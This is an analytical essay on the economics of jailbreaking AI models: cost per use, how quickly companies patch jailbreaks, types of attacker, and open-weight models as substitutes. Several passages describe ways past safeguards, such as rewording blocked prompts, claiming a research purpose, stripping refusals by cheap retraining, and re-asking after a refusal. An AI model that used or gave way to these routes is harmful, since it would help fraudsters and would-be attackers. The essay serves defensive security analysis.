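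How many uses attackers get also depends on how closely the company watches. Suppose each use has a chance q of revealing the jailbreak to the company, which then blocks it at once. Attackers get 1/q uses on average, so each use costs F × q. The $1,050 jailbreak costs $10.50 a use if the chance of detection is 1%, and $105 if it is 10%. This gives attackers a reason to keep a good jailbreak private and use it sparingly.

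All this assumes that a repair stops more than the exact prompt. Timm and colleagues pointed out that companies patch widely circulated prompts, but the trick behind them still works. Fast repairs are worth much less when attackers can cheaply reword a blocked prompt. Suppose the company blocks each prompt after ten uses, and rewording it takes $20 worth of work. Over 500 uses, attackers pay $1,050 for the first prompt and $20 for each of the next forty-nine, a total of $2,030, or about $4 a use. If every repair forced them to start again from nothing, they would pay $105 a use.

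There is little public evidence on how long jailbreaks last. The UK AI Security Institute partly credits companies' efforts to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks for better protection against biological misuse, but it doesn't publish repair times. Its ten-minute break is evidence that at least one repair was slow, since the expert used a weakness that was already public.

We can't learn much more from the recent cases. Within three weeks of releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic had a filter against the technique that Amazon's researchers reported, but it had shut the model off for most of that time, so we can't tell how long the technique would have kept working on a running service. After each of OpenAI's fixes to GPT-5.6, AISI found new jailbreaks, often within hours. If real attackers, who have less information, were anywhere near as quick, defenders would get only a short break even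 if they fixed each jailbreak the same day.

The evidence is better for ordinary software, where publishing a fix can help attackers. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) studied security fixes that Firefox's programmers had published but not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. These exploits work on anyone who hasn't received the update, so a criminal who used one on 10,000 people would spend about ten cents per victim.

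An AI company that runs its own model can change its filters for every user at once, without having to publish what it changed. So jailbreaks of such models might stop working sooner than browser exploits do, provided the company notices them.

Companies could settle much of this from their own records. Once a company knows about a jailbreak, it can search its old logs to count how often people used it and how many days passed between the first use and the repair. Testers could then try to bypass the repair and record how long that took. With these numbers, anyone could convert the cost of finding a jailbreak into the cost of using one.

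The price of a solved CAPTCHA is already a cost per use, so it needs no such conversion. For a jailbreak, we need the number of uses as well as the expert hours or dollars it took to find. The time to first jailbreak is a worse measure because it ignores what happens after the jailbreak is found. A jailbreak that someone finds on the first day and the company blocks on the second, after ten uses, probably does less harm than one that someone finds in another model in the third week and that works for a year. Yet the second model looks safer if we measure only the time to first jailbreak.

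Defenders can also make attackers spend money or effort on every attack instead of only once. If every use of a jailbreak carries a 20% chance of losing a $5 account, each use costs a dollar more on average, even for someone who copied the jailbreak from a forum. Herley gives a similar example: operating systems can shuffle where each program's parts sit in memory, so an exploit that works on one computer may fail on the next. The attacker must then redo some of the work for each victim.

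### Does the attacker need millions of successes or one?

How much a repeated cost hurts depends on how many people the attacker has to reach. Herley calls an attack *scalable* if attacking twice as many people costs hardly any more. In symbols, if C(N) is the cost of attacking N people,

C(2N) ≪ 2 × C(N)

Spam is scalable. An attack that requires an hour's research on each victim isn't, because its cost grows in proportion to N.

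Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, compares what two attackers can do with $2,800. One can send 350 million emails. The other spends an hour on each person and can reach 386. To earn as much as the spammer, she has to make about 900,000 times as much from each person she attacks.

Spammers have almost no room for extra costs. The pharmacy ads that Kanich and colleagues followed brought in $7.86 per million emails. An extra thousandth of a cent per email would have added $10 per million, and the campaign would have lost money even with no other expenses. For attackers like this, averages are the right measure. A filter that doubles the cost per delivered message can end the business, and defenders don't need to worry about the few messages that still get through.

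The targeted attacker's difficulty is finding people who are worth the effort. Herley notes that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, so someone who attacks people one at a time should ignore nearly everyone. But she can't see directly who will fall for the attack and have money she can take. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a good target, and she needs one attack in 20 to succeed. She has to look for signs, such as a job or an address, that are 500 times as common among good targets as among everybody else:

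(1/20) / (1/10,000) = 500

Few signs are that informative. Herley gives the example of mammograms, which after decades of work are only about 14 times as likely to come back positive for a woman who has cancer as for one who doesn't.

This suggests a defence that most measures would miss. Herley proposes that banks create fake accounts to waste attackers' time. Suppose a thief spends $1 breaking into each account and one account in 100 yields $150, so she makes an average of 50 cents per account. If the bank adds one fake account for each real one, only one in 200 yields anything, and she loses an average of 25 cents per account. Her cost per success has doubled from $100 to $200. But the real accounts are as easy to break into as before, so a tester who measured the attack success rate against them would find no improvement.

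People who want to cause a catastrophe differ from other attackers because they may want only one success. Suppose 1,000 people want a jailbroken model's help with a biological weapon. Of these, 990 could spend $1,000 on a jailbreak, nine could spend $50,000, and one could spend $1 million. Suppose also that anyone who can afford the jailbreak has a 1% chance of carrying out an attack in a given year.

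| Cost of a jailbreak | People who can afford it | Chance of at least one attack in a year |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1,000 | almost 100% |
| $5,000 | 10 | 9.6% |
| $100,000 | 1 | 1% |

The average budget in this group is $2,440. A company that compared the $5,000 price of a jailbreak with that average would conclude that its safeguards were more than sufficient, although ten people could still pay. Even so, the safeguards cut the risk by about nine tenths by shutting out the other 990 people.

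The number that matters for this kind of attacker is how many capable and willing people remain, and we know very little about it. Some of the best public evidence is in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), from Tech Against Terrorism, which has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which someone used AI as an assistant, with more than 70 deaths. The article's main concern is people who radicalise themselves online. They probably have less money and skill than an organised group, so making jailbreaks even moderately expensive would help against them.

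Many models will help without a jailbreak. Tech Against Terrorism put terrorism-related requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. When the request stated a harmful purpose, the models complied 17% of the time. When the same request claimed to be for research, which an attacker can do in one sentence, they complied 42% of the time.

The most compliant of the 27 models also matters more to her than the average. If 26 models always refused and one always complied, the average compliance rate would be under 4%, but she could get everything she wanted from the one that complied.

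Such help can make a real difference to amateurs. In AISI's research on people without a scientific background, those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. An expert might gain much less. A safeguard that stops only amateurs may therefore still deny help to the people who would benefit from it most. For this reason, testers should measure how long a jailbreak takes novices as well as experts.

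Irregular accepts that cost per success doesn't suit attackers who can't keep trying. If a jailbreak attempt costs $1 and works 1% of the time, someone who can repeat it freely will pay $100 on average. But someone who expects to be arrested after three failures has only about a 3% chance of ever succeeding, however much money she has. For her, the success rate over three tries is a more useful measure than the cost per success.

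Attackers' income is a good measure for spam but almost useless for rare catastrophes, because the attacks usually earn nothing. They are also too rare for a count to be informative. Five years without one would still be compatible with a true rate of 0.6 a year, by the same calculation that applies to testers who find no jailbreaks. Better evidence about the people who attempt these attacks would help most. AI companies can see some of them in their logs, and courts see others. A jailbreak price of $5,000 would be reassuring if nearly all of them turned out to be amateurs with a few hundred dollars, but much less so if even one well-funded group were among them.

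### Can the attacker go elsewhere?

So far the attacker has had to break one particular model. In practice, she can compare the cost of a jailbreak with the cost of the next best way to get what she wants. If another tool does the job equally well, nobody will pay more for the jailbreak than that tool costs. If the guarded model is better, she will also pay for the difference:

most she would pay = cost of the substitute + extra value of the guarded model

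A fraudster who makes $13,000 a month with a leading company's model and $12,000 with an open-weight one would pay up to $1,000 a month to jailbreak the leading model. If a jailbreak costs $500 a month, she pays for it and keeps $12,500. If safeguards raise the price to $2,000, she switches to the open-weight model and makes $500 a month less. Raising the price further, to $50,000, doesn't affect her.

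Open-weight models are the extreme case because their makers lose control of them on release. The UK AI Security Institute explains that people can switch off any separate filters and that the maker can't patch a weakness once the model is on other people's machines. A jailbreak of such a model therefore never expires, so in the earlier formula L has no limit and the cost per use goes towards zero.

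Removing the model's own refusals is cheap too. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, someone with one graphics card and less than $200 retrained a 70-billion-parameter model to refuse only about 1% of requests. Larger models are harder to alter, but researchers have done it with the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. The process can make a model less capable, but two altered models in Tech Against Terrorism's test still complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

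Most attackers don't have to do this work themselves. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had trained specifically to lack safeguards. Casper also reports that people who make sexual images of children already prefer open models, because these run on the user's own device, where there is little moderation. This is fairly direct evidence that some attackers go elsewhere.

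Sometimes a model has hardly any safeguards to remove. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that all failed against Anthropic's guarded models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's maker, but government testers also met little resistance from similar models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, the researchers simply asked again.

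The substitutes are also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a long attempt to break into AISI's simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse.

FAR.AI's search for a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 put the price of one at over $14,200. That price is irrelevant to an attacker if GLM-5.3 can do what she wants. The price matters only for tasks that the best open-weight models can't yet do, and the number of those tasks depends on how far behind the models are.

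### How far behind are open-weight models?

The latest estimate is that open-weight models trail closed ones by about three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the best open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

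The lag changes over time. It was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Several earlier flagship models were roughly two to six months behind at launch. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives an average of four months from January to May 2026, measured on a different index.

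The lag seems to be longer for hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) bases its estimate on tests of GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the paper's index of hacking skills. In July, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

A general index can hide a big gap in a particular skill. Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind on Raschka's index when its weights came out in July. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British institute and its American counterpart, found that it did significantly worse than the newest closed models on hacking tasks. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5.

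The choice of test also matters. *How far behind are open models*, which combines results from 17 tests, puts the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. AISI suggests that one possible reason for such differences is that companies trying to catch up tune their models for well-known tests. If so, the results from public tests make open-weight models look like better substitutes than they are.

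An attacker also needs somewhere to run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so she would have to rent hardware or find someone willing to host an altered copy. Models small enough for a consumer graphics card take longer to catch up with the leading models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from August 2025, puts that delay at a year or less. An amateur working alone at home may therefore be several months further behind than Raschka's 93 days suggests.

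For someone who wants help with hacking, six or seven months is probably a better guide than three. None of the estimates covers biological weapons, and AISI warns against applying its results to other skills.

### What the delay is worth

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* gives the best answer to the objection that spending so much on guarding closed models is pointless if open-weight models catch up within months. Toner accepts that dangerous abilities will spread. The first model with a given ability may be extremely expensive to train, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. Someone who wants to attack a power grid needs only a model that is good enough, and within a few years that model may run on a laptop.

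But Toner argues that the months in between are valuable, because defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Toner calls this period an *adaptation buffer*. Defenders could use it to help power companies improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, or stockpile protective equipment. The buffer gets longer if companies delay the spread of an ability, or if researchers predict the ability earlier.

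The best example so far is from software security. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, everyone had access to GLM-5.3, a model that could build sophisticated exploits by itself.

It is harder to say how much those five months achieved. Finding a vulnerability protects nobody until the maker fixes it and users install the fix, and Ament and colleagues showed that GLM-5.3 could exploit Firefox's fixes before users installed them. The achievement also depends on whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense, which is an old dispute. Finding half of the vulnerabilities worth exploiting was a big step if the software had 20,000 of them, but if it had ten million, attackers with GLM-5.3 will find others almost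 as easily as before. A useful test would give GLM-5.3 the same search budget on the software before and after the fixes and compare the cost of each vulnerability it finds.

Other preparations, such as a stockpile of masks, work against a pathogen no matter which model helped design it or how many other pathogens the attacker could have chosen.

The buffer also depends on the closed model's safeguards holding. Suppose a guarded model gains a dangerous ability 180 days before any open-weight model does. If someone posts a universal jailbreak on day 20 and it keeps working, defenders get only 20 days. If the company permanently blocks it ten days later, defenders get 170 days in total. Ten days of access would make little difference to a fraud business that needs it for months, but might be enough for someone planning a single attack.

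Toner acknowledges that this could fail if AI advances so quickly that several new threats arrive at once, or if the preparations take longer than the buffer lasts. The buffer could also end without warning if someone finds a technique that makes open-weight models already in circulation much better at hacking.

A second objection is that the ceiling may be less firm than the lag suggests. Many people who misuse AI may be too unskilled or too lazy to set up another model. If so, safeguards on the most popular products keep some of their value even after an open-weight model has caught up. To test this, researchers could wait until a company blocks a jailbreak that a seller relies on, then use test orders to see whether customers stay once the seller switches to an open-weight model. If sales recover within a week, the substitute is about as good as the original, but if they stay down by half,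 the safeguards did more than the lag alone would suggest.

The price of a jailbreak and the attack success rate can mislead when an open-weight model would fulfill the test requests anyway. Companies should report results separately for tasks that are still beyond the best open-weight models, and update the list of tasks whenever a new open-weight model comes out. Anthropic's severity scale similarly gives a jailbreak no credit for what free tools can already do. For an attacker with a good substitute, the most informative number is how much worse off she is after switching to it, which for the fraudster was $500 a month.
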